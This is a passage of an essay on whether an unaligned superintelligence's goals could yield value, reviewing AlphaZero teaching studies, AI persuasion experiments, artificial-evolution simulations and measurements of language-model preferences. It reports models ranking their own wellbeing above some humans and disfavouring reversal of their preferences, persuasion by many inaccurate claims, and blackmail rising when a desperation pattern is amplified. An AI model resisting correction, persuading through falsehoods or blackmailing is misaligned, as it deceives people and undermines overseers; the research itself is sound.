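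Nagel's reply seems right insofar as our failure to interpret a mind depends on us as well as on the mind. But even if Davidson's stronger conclusion were true, it would not rule out a paperclip maximiser. The machine would agree with us about arithmetic, chemistry and the position of the Moon. Like us, it would want energy, accurate maps and protection from damage. An interpreter could use thousands of these shared beliefs and instrumental wants to work out that it ultimately wanted paperclips. Davidson could insist that charity also requires agreement about what is worth wanting for its own sake, but he does not say how much, and the example seems easy to understand without it.

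Charity can also mislead anyone who uses it to study machines, because an interpreter who assumes that a machine wants mostly good things will tend to find that it does. If a machine arranges stones in neat spirals, the charitable explanation is that it likes beauty, but it may be minimising some quantity that happens to be small in spirals. To tell the difference, the interpreter would need to find a case where a less beautiful arrangement makes the quantity smaller, and see which arrangement the machine chooses.

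### Beauty that humans could not see

Even if we knew that a machine cared about beauty, we might be unable to see the beauty in what it made. A theory from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes this possibility precise. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposes that an observer finds a thing beautiful to the extent that its existing knowledge lets it describe the thing in few bits, and interesting while it is still learning to describe the thing in fewer.

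Progress is the number of bits saved. If a listener first needs 10,000 bits to store a piece of music, then notices a recurring theme and needs only 7,000, the discovery counts as 3,000 bits of progress. Television static and a blank wall are both boring because neither allows progress, static because it can't be compressed and the wall because it can't be compressed any further.

Humans and a machine could share this standard and still react very differently to the same object. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a short program can generate them all. A machine that recognised them would save nearly a million bits, while a person who didn't would save none. Someone could explain this pattern to the person, who could check it by running the program. Other patterns might be too large for any human brain to hold. We could then confirm that the machine's description was shorter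 and produced the right result, but we would never experience seeing why.

We would not necessarily be missing something valuable. Beauty in Schmidhuber's theory is relative to an observer, so an object can be beautiful to the machine and ugly to us without either of us being wrong. The theory also gives odd results for the test cases. A paperclip universe scores well on beauty because it is very easy to describe, requiring only one squiggle and the positions of the copies. It scores very badly on interest, because after the first few squiggles there is almost nothing left to learn. The theorem-provers might do much better on interest if they kept finding general results that summarised many smaller ones.

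Yudkowsky has objected that an agent could earn endless compression progress from something worthless. It could build a box that encrypts a long string of zeros, displays the result, and then reveals the key. Before the key appears, a million encrypted zeros look like static and take about a million bits to store. Afterwards, the agent can store them as a short program and a key of a few hundred bits. It could repeat this forever with new keys. Humans can follow every step of this process, so our lack of enthusiasm doesn't come from missing a hidden pattern. We understand how the box produces compression progress and conclude that this standard leaves out something we care about.

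### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that humans can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many human chess concepts in its network, although nothing in its training rewarded it for thinking like a person. The rules of chess and the goal of winning were apparently enough for it to develop these concepts.

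Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that humans did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had evaluated, and looked for a simple direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step.

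The researchers then looked for concepts that another player could learn. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They also dropped any concept they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's. These steps removed more than 98% of the candidates. Many of those were already familiar or applied to only one position, so their removal doesn't show that humans couldn't have learned them. But the researchers did choose the concepts they showed the grandmasters partly for being teachable.

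The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with no labels to show which puzzles shared a concept. They first solved a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before learning | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
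|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since it had only four participants and the later puzzles may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied surprising moves unrelated to the tested concepts would have helped rule this out.

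One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. If the pawn had not advanced, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas with words such as "clever" and "very nice", though one called a move "not natural".

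So people can come to admire a plan they would not have found. But the grandmasters already wanted to win, and they learned new ways to do it from AlphaZero. They could see that the queen sacrifice worked, because it led to a better position by a standard they accepted.

The theorem-proving machine could teach a mathematician wonderful techniques, and she could use them to prove her own theorems without coming to think that the galaxies should consist of proofs nobody reads. Even if she eventually agreed, we would want to know how the machine had changed her mind.

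### Insight and persuasion

A machine that can explain an unfamiliar value may also be very good at talking people into it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

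The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

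The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants were also about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Feeling that one has gained insight is therefore weak evidence of having gained it. The same would apply to someone who left a conversation with a superintelligence feeling that she finally understood why the universe it preferred was magnificent.

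Much of the effect faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. But how long a change of mind lasts doesn't by itself show whether it was an insight, because people forget true things and successful brainwashing could last for life. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, since some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the humans. The attitude experiments were about policies, so they don't show that an AI could change what people value for its own sake.

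A better test is whether the same persuader could have led similar people to the opposite conclusion. If a machine can convince 80% of listeners that the theorem-provers' universe is wonderful, and 80% of similar listeners that it is worthless, we learn nothing about that universe from the machine's success with either group. Unequal success would be more informative but still hard to interpret. People might accept one conclusion more readily because it is true, or because it flatters them.

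The grandmasters showed what they had learned from AlphaZero by solving new puzzles without its help. People could similarly show that they understood a machine's preference by predicting which of two unfamiliar arrangements it would choose. But they could predict its choices perfectly without sharing the preference, just as a dealer may know exactly which stamps a collector will love and feel nothing for any of them.

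### What would settle the matter

An experiment could distinguish people who do not understand a preference from people who understand it but do not care about it. Researchers could train a machine to prefer certain patterns of coloured tiles for a reason no human shares, then teach people to predict its choices, as AlphaZero's examples taught the grandmasters. The researchers would not let the machine argue for its preference. A comparison group would spend as long learning to predict a randomly drawn rule. Months later, the researchers could ask both groups how much they would give up for more such patterns to exist somewhere they would never visit.

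If people who could predict the machine's choices remained indifferent to what it preferred, ignorance would be a poor explanation for their indifference. If they came to value the machine's patterns but the comparison group did not come to value its own patterns, that would be some evidence that understanding can reveal value in an alien goal. If both groups grew fond of their patterns, familiarity would be the more likely cause.

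This method would not work for preferences too complex for any human to learn. We could still ask whether anyone in the resulting universe suffers or flourishes, but we would have to rely on the machine's account of any value that depended on the purpose behind it. We would have more reason to trust that account if people had already checked the machine's explanations of simpler goals and found that it did not exaggerate their value.

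## Whether a worthless goal would produce valuable things along the way

To fill the galaxies with paperclips, a machine would first have to work out the physics and engineering, map the stars and find a way to travel between them. This work is part of the arrangement, but the three imaginary judges ignored it by looking at each universe only after the machine had finished. If the building took billions of years and involved discoveries, journeys and perhaps minds, a universe of paperclips might have a valuable history even though the paperclips were worthless.

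### How long an efficient machine stays curious

Yudkowsky expects that history to be dull. In a 2009 essay on boredom, he argues that people want novelty for its own sake. They don't tire of breathing or thinking, but between those extremes they want a steady supply of new things that teach them something. Playing one level of a video game forever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time. Boredom probably evolved because it led our ancestors to explore, but people now explore even when it serves no further purpose. One reader objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, so the human taste for novelty may be weaker than Yudkowsky's own.

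A paperclip maximiser would also have to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. Yudkowsky expects it to do a lot of research at first, and perhaps to spend a long time gathering resources before making any paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would think less and less, and repeat its most efficient method until it ran out of matter.

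In a later online discussion, a critic replied that curiosity is useful for almost any goal. New knowledge of mathematics, or of how other civilisations behave, could help a machine handle unfamiliar situations. The critic expected a paperclip maximiser to study the history that produced it, to stop its own parts from drifting towards other goals, and to play games that resemble encounters with aliens. The critic said its life could fill many books more interesting than any yet written, and thought it somewhat likely that this life would contain more value than human history so far, though much less than an aligned AI would produce.

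The size of the universe supports this reply. If research could make paperclip production one part in a million more efficient, it would be worth devoting up to about a millionth of everything the machine controls to that research. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, that is 20,000 galaxies. But the machine would use only as much as the research required. If a laboratory the size of the Moon were enough, it would build one and turn everything else into paperclips.

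The machine might also run out of useful things to discover. Another critic pointed out that some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning no single procedure can solve every case, so there may always be more to work on. A commenter answered that an agent can often avoid such problems, citing games that computers play almost perfectly. Chess endgame databases, which programmers build by checking every possibility, list perfect moves that often make no sense to people and illustrate no general idea. Weak players also seem to have few coherent strategies, middling players many, and near-perfect players few again.

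AlphaZero can't calculate everything, so it needs ideas like the ones the grandmasters admired. A superintelligence would also need ideas while it faced problems too large to solve outright. Making the same squiggle again with a method that already works doesn't look like such a problem.

Yudkowsky replied to the first critic that he wasn't sure anyone would be there to see these discoveries, and that certainly nobody would be happy about them. The critic suggested that a machine which tracks its progress towards a goal might have something like happiness. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses happiness with something much simpler. He argues that people who don't understand happiness tend to define it simply, and since simple mechanisms are useful to many kinds of agent, happiness then appears useful to all of them. This is a fair warning about defining happiness too simply, but it doesn't justify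 his certainty that nobody would be happy.

### A civilisation of paperclip makers

In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggests that a world devoted to paperclips could be surprisingly rich. Its machines would need enormous amounts of steel, so they would have to explore other planets, find new sources of energy and perhaps fuse lighter elements into iron, as stars do. Creative work might require something like play and art. If the machines ran different software so that the best approaches could win, some might learn to cooperate and form communities, with their own versions of friendship, tribalism and hatred. Arun points to life on Earth, where natural selection favours whatever copies itself and has still led to science, music and everything else we value.

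Arun thinks the outcome depends on whether a central authority enforces the goal. If none does, a machine that put slightly more energy into copying itself and less into paperclips would leave more descendants, and paperclip-making would eventually become vestigial. Under a central authority, the machines would be more like the cells of a single body. Arun expects some to go rogue anyway, as cancer cells do, and a few might survive because destroying them would take more resources than tolerating them.

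If paperclip-making died out, the resulting universe would not be the one the original machine preferred. Even if that universe were wonderful, it would show only that the machine might fail to get what it wanted. A superintelligence would also foresee this danger and try to prevent it. Natural selection requires heritable differences between copies, and a careful designer could allow very few of them.

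Suppose the machine wants one probe at every star in 20 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. The number of probes would have to double only about 71 times. Suppose each probe also checks its software against a 100-bit checksum, a short code that reveals damage. A randomly damaged copy would pass about once in 10³⁰ times. Even if every probe's software were damaged on the first attempt, the chance that any copy would pass is less than one in 500 million.

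A checksum wouldn't stop a machine clever enough to change its own goals deliberately, and the checking equipment could fail over trillions of years of repairs. Arun's rogue machines are therefore possible, but they would have to survive an opponent far more capable than an immune system.

### What artificial evolution produces

Researchers have looked for evidence about whether competition keeps producing new things by building small simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves and compete. *TerraLingua* (2026) calls evolution open-ended if it continues to produce novel and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. Few artificial systems have managed this. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), most adapt quickly at first and then stagnate around one fairly good solution.

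Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, found a ceiling of this kind. Most evolutionary programs score individuals on a task the designer chose. Sharma removed the score and let survival depend on physical limits, such as how much energy an individual used. In 7 of 12 runs, new genetic changes kept appearing and lasting over 10,000 generations, but the complexity of the individuals levelled off in all seven. Sharma then let individuals release a long-lasting chemical into their surroundings, hoping that a changing environment would keep complexity rising. This made no difference to complexity compared with control runs in which the chemical had no effect.

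The cooperation in Arun's story has firmer support. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. The programs met in pairs, had limited energy, and could reproduce only by writing their own code over their partner's. One instruction let a program steal its partner's energy, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Programs that could copy themselves emerged and mostly stopped stealing, even when they met partners at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. In a later experiment, they came to favour an arithmetic problem that rewarded both partners over a safer one that each could solve alone.

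But "cooperation" in the main experiment means only that a program doesn't take its partner's energy. The program still overwrites its partner's code, so this is far from friendship. Stealing also persisted. When Jha and colleagues made stealing easier to evolve and varied how much a thief could take, thieves made up about 8% to 31% of the population on average.

How much variety survives seems to depend heavily on which rivals compete with each other. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) simulated patterns that copy themselves across a grid and used a fixed formula to decide which of two patterns wins. When patterns could compete with any others, one type usually took over with little or no variation. When they competed only with others nearby, and the formula sometimes evaluated the two rivals in combination, a leading type coexisted with many variants.

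Similarly, Jha and colleagues found that when some places had more energy than others, programs that met only their neighbours became complex, while those that met partners from anywhere stayed simple. Varied tasks can also help. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that when programs were divided among linked groups with different tasks, simple solutions became stepping stones to harder ones.

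Distance might therefore make a real machine civilisation more varied, because galaxies are so far apart that most competition would be local. But distance would not create variety without competition, for example if a single superintelligence sent the same design everywhere and prevented changes.

Even programs written to defeat one another can come to behave alike. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to defeat the earlier ones. Across 96 separate runs, the programs got better at beating opponents they had never met, and programs from different runs came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak, and completing it would take exponentially many rounds.

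None of these programs is like a superintelligence, and a few thousand generations on a computer are a poor guide to what would happen over billions of years, which is how long biological evolution has kept producing new forms. But the experiments suggest that competition produces lasting novelty only under certain conditions. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to avoid those conditions, since variation among its machines puts its goal at risk.

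### Suffering that serves a purpose

By-products can also be terrible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses "incidental" for the risk that someone pursuing a large-scale goal will unintentionally cause suffering on a cosmic scale. Factory farming is a smaller precedent. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, but the demand for cheap meat has led to methods that make them suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

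Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might create suffering because suffering is useful. Pain helps animals avoid harm, and the fact that it evolved suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of workers might build them to feel pain for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but a superintelligence with no equals might have no such reason to care what its workers felt. If it simulated people or the evolution of life, those simulations could add to the suffering.

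The workers might not get any pleasure in return. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that fear and anger prompt specific responses, such as escape or attack, while joy prompts play, which builds skills and friendships that help later. A central planner might want workers to respond to trouble in fixed ways but gain little from their having friends and resources of their own. This conflicts with Arun's guess that creative work would need play. Both could be right if researchers need joy and miners don't, but a universe of paperclips would probably need many more miners than researchers.

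Competition between machines would not necessarily make the workers happier. Hanson expects digital minds in a competitive economy to be mostly happy, but Bostrom points out that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. Even a machine with an admirable goal could make its workers suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian superintelligence that believes each second's delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. It might send robots that suffer if painless ones would take longer to design.

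All of this assumes that useful pain has to feel bad, but a robot could avoid damage by responding to a number without feeling anything. The same doubt applies to good by-products, such as joy from curiosity. Anyone who thinks a paperclip universe would contain that joy should also take seriously the possibility that useful pain would bring misery.

### A hundred-millionth of what is possible

In the 2018 discussion of good successors, Christiano expected little value from by-products because nobody would be trying to produce it. Even if an AI wanted a certain kind of object to exist, and those objects turned out to be conscious and to have valuable experiences, he thought there would probably be too little valuable experience to matter morally.

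A rough calculation shows how small the accidental value might be. Suppose a millionth of the machine's resources goes to research, and this research is 1% as valuable as the best use of those resources. The research would then produce 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, of the value of the best possible universe.

But one part in a hundred million could still be worth more than all of human history. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If the best use of a star is to support that many good lives, a hundred-millionth of its potential equals 10¹⁷ good lives. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so the by-products from one star would be worth about a million times as much as human history, even if all those people's lives had been as good. If value is proportional to resources, the by-products from 20 billion galaxies would be worth as much as 200 galaxies put to their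 best use.

The critic who compared the machine's life with human history and Christiano, who was thinking of what a better AI would achieve, could therefore both be right. But the one-millionth and 1% figures are both guesses. If value requires experience and the research is done without consciousness, the 1% becomes zero.

The same arithmetic applies to suffering. If the machine also spends a ten-thousandth of its resources on workers whose lives are as bad, per unit of resources, as the research is good, the loss is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times the gain from research. The universe would be worse than an empty one and contain far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. The by-products are good overall only if such workers use less than a millionth of the machine's resources.

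### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could study how much an efficient machine keeps exploring by training agents to pursue one fixed goal in simulated worlds of increasing size and duration. The worlds would need problems too large to solve outright. If the share of effort spent on exploring fell towards zero as the worlds grew, Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip maximiser would look right. If the share levelled off above zero, research might take up a substantial part of a real universe.

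Researchers could test Arun's story by starting with self-copying programs that share a goal, then varying how many copying errors get through, how far apart the programs are, and whether a central program destroys those that stray. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) gives a reason to look for a threshold, because open-ended growth took off in its simulations when random disturbances kept creating new possibilities and there were enough resources to exploit them. A paperclip maximiser would have the resources but would try to suppress the disturbances.

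Engineers could also build worker systems with and without a general pain-like signal and compare how much work each does with the same amount of energy. If the signal didn't help, a superintelligence would have little reason to include it. If it did help, we would still need a theory of consciousness to know whether the workers felt anything.

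## What the preferences of today's AI systems show

By-products matter most if a machine's goal is worthless, and whether it would be worthless is partly a question of fact. Barnett expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up human concepts of value, while Soares expects a tangle of drives that could settle into almost anything. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the evidence comes from large language models, which developers train first to predict human text and then to act as helpful assistants.

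### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure what such models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, a devastating asteroid strike, and AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and put the options in both orders because some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for.

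They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μₓ with a spread σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the means into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 1. The model should then choose the fall in poverty about 76% of the time. If the kayak's mean were −2, the figure would be about 98%.

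The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a model has many chances to contradict itself. If 500 means and 500 spreads can predict choices that weren't used in the fitting, the preferences are fairly orderly. Across 23 models, these predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, were also rarer. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

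Coherent preferences alone don't show that a model wants anything. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would have perfectly coherent preferences without caring about the outcomes described. The important questions for the future are which outcomes a model ranks highly and whether that ranking affects what it does.

### Lives at ten to one

Some of the rankings disturbed the researchers. To compare human lives, they varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted the utility, U, to the curve U = a ln N + b for each country. They used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and one atheist's life as much as about ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing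 of other AIs above that of some humans.

These exchange rates can make a small difference look large. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b produces a rate of ten to one. If a is 0.5 for both, a gap of 1.15 produces the same rate. Ten to one is still far from an equal weighting of lives.

Other results were mixed. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which is reassuring. But they also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and ranked reversals of their strongest preferences especially low. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

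These preferences are unjust from a cosmopolitan standpoint, but they are very different from a preference for paperclips. Favouring one nationality over another is a common human fault, and even the unfair rankings are about people's lives and wellbeing.

### How much depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the form of the answer, for example by listing the options in reverse or asking for the words of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries.

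They then gave GPT-4o a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country in each pair, and it produced a hierarchy, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a settled preference for some nationalities, but it doesn't account for the exchange rates. A person who thinks all lives are equal would save nine Americans over one Japanese person. If GPT-4o really chose the one, it wasn't just breaking a tie. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't rule this out. The neutral answers might also come from training the model to answer that all lives are equal, without changing how it chooses when that answer isn't available.

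Other changes to the question make less difference. Mazeika and colleagues got similar rankings from GPT-4o in seven languages, with typing errors, and with options labelled "Red" and "Blue". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term benefits. Changing the labels barely affected most models' answers, but changing the surrounding story moved some models' preference for the long term by more than 20 percentage points. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that some models' stated preferences matched their behaviour well, although their reports about their own wellbeing generally changed with the wording. So a ranking can be quite stable under one kind of question and still change when the question allows a different kind of answer.

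### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

An agent's final preference has to steer its choices, and picking "A" on a questionnaire is a very weak form of steering. Zhou and Ackerman (2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) tested whether the rankings affect anything beyond such answers. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. If it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the finished work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

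| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but the outcomes they had ranked highly made no detectable difference to their writing. If a person said she would much rather save one group than another and then worked equally hard for both, we might doubt that she cared, or we might think that she always does her best at work. A model trained to serve every user equally well could likewise have real preferences that don't affect its translations.

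The models did worse work when success would help a harmful cause, one that their developers had probably trained them to oppose. The purpose of a task can therefore affect how well a model does it. The models may have been acting on a value or following a trained habit of refusing to help, and we can't tell which from the experiment. A better test would let a model give up something, such as points it could use on a later task, to bring about the outcome it had ranked highest.

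### What models like most

A superintelligence would search for what it most preferred, and researchers at the Center for AI Safety have tried a small version of that search. Their paper *AI Wellbeing* describes inputs they optimised until a model preferred them to almost anything else. A text passage optimised for the model Qwen 2.5 72B describes homely things such as sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, the "smell of just-baked bread" and a loved one's hand. In what the researchers call contrived settings, models chose such passages over saving a human life.

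The images were much stranger. The researchers adjusted pixels little by little to strengthen the models' preference for the image. The results look like noise to humans, but when the researchers asked what the images showed, the models described kittens, baby pandas, and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

Both sides could cite this result as support. Barnett could say that the models like kittens and babies, as people do. Yudkowsky could say that a powerful search for a familiar preference produced something no human would want, as his argument about the fragility of value predicts. The outcome would depend on the machine's goal. A machine that wanted kittens to exist, and understood that the noise contained none, would make kittens, while one that wanted its own detectors to report kittens might fill the galaxies with noise. Today's image recognition is easy to fool, so the result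 may reflect a flaw in the models' vision more than their preferences.

The same project measured which conversations models rate as good or bad for them. The researchers gave a model transcripts labelled as its own conversations and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad" (Williams 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). Creative work scored +1.32, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63. Williams argues that the answers could reflect a feeling, a preference, a judgement about which conversation was better, or a role the model was playing. We would still learn something about the model's values if the answers reflected a judgement or a preference, but if the model was playing a role, we might learn only what the character would say.

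Research on taste also finds both overlap and difference between models and humans. *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026), a study of Korean pop music, reviews earlier work and reports that models pick up real aesthetic signals but may judge quite differently from humans or experts. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared four commercial models with 2,513 people who rated the attractiveness of faces. The models gave faces higher ratings than people did, and the age of the face was the only feature that predicted the ratings of both humans and models. All the models except Grok agreed strongly with one another. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the company that ran it sells beauty advice. Attractiveness ratings also don't show whether a model would want more such faces in the universe.

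Some people have asked models what they would do with unlimited power. *What Do LLMs "Want" Under an Unbounded Prompt?* looks for a pattern of tools, power and meaning in the answers, but its author asks others to repeat the test and to try removing the phrase "unlimited resources" from the prompt. In the *AI Roundtable Debate*, the company Opper had six models discuss what to make from a blank universe. One model favoured recreating a universe like ours, because it is known to produce beauty, science and love, and described the other models as stressing diversity, resilience and sentience. A thoughtful person might give these answers, but we would also expect them from a program that predicts what such a person would write.

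### When two copies talk

Researchers can also give a model no task and observe what it does. Anthropic did this with two copies of Claude Opus 4, letting them talk freely, and described the results in the system card, a report published with the model in May 2025. The conversations tended to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, with effusive gratitude, mystical language and strings of emojis. Some ended in little more than descriptions of silence.

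Of two secondary accounts, the online primer *Claude 4* puts the frequency at 90–100% of open-ended conversations, and the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts it at about 100%. Later tests, summarised in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, suggest that the conversations vary more. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, consciousness was Opus 4's most common main topic, but it was the main topic in only about 35% of them. The higher figures may include every conversation that turned to consciousness or spirituality at some point.

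One explanation is that Claude likes such conversations and moves towards them when nobody wants anything else. Another is that each copy agrees with the other and goes slightly further. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer Jake Eaton calls the behaviour "some sort of feedback loop". If each reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first, so a slight tendency to escalate would be enough. A third explanation is that the copies are imitating the many human stories in which artificial minds meet and discuss their own existence.

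The topic varies by model. Consciousness dominated about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, while Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself, and Opus 4.6 about whether what it says is just a performance. This suggests that the drift depends on the details of each model's training and is not a taste that all language models share. Researchers could distinguish a preference from a feedback loop by pairing Claude with a partner that kept changing the subject. If Claude repeatedly brought the conversation back to cosmic unity, a preference would be the better explanation.

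### Sharing human values or only describing them

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because people mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable. But people also write crime novels and war propaganda, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too.

A language model can express many sets of values. Mazeika and colleagues told one to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. The helpful assistant's preferences could likewise be those of a character the model is playing.

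Close agreement with humans doesn't settle the matter either. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a program with no preferences could do this. Suppose that in each pair, 70% of people would choose the same story. Two people picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a program that always named the more popular story would agree with a random person 70% of the time.

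Sharing a value and describing it may differ less in a machine than in a person. Williams discusses research at Anthropic that found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts. The model used the same patterns for the assistant's emotions as for those of users and characters in stories, as we would expect if it were describing a character. But when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often. If a machine always acted as a kind character would, it might build much the same universe as a kind machine. The danger is that something could switch it to another character.

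We would have better evidence that models share human values if their preferences survived changes in wording and role, and if they gave things up to satisfy those preferences without being asked. If the preferences instead followed whatever role the prompt suggested and disappeared when acting on them required giving something up, that would be better evidence that models only describe values. The results so far slightly favour the second possibility, mainly because preferred outcomes didn't lead models to write better essays, but no experiment has tested both possibilities thoroughly.

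Models may share only some human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' answers with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and finds that advanced models have a "crystallized value core" that doesn't reflect the diversity of human values. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, probably because they learned from much the same text. This complicates the hope that an AI would absorb the whole mixture of human values, which made an unaligned AI look much less risky in Shah's lottery. People whose values are in the core might do better than under a representative mixture, and everyone else would do worse.

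### Whether the values would last

A model that shares our values today might lose them with more training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to agree with a simulated assembly of American citizens. After two passes through about 10,000 questions, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers wanted to make the model's preferences fairer, but a similar amount of training could presumably make them worse.

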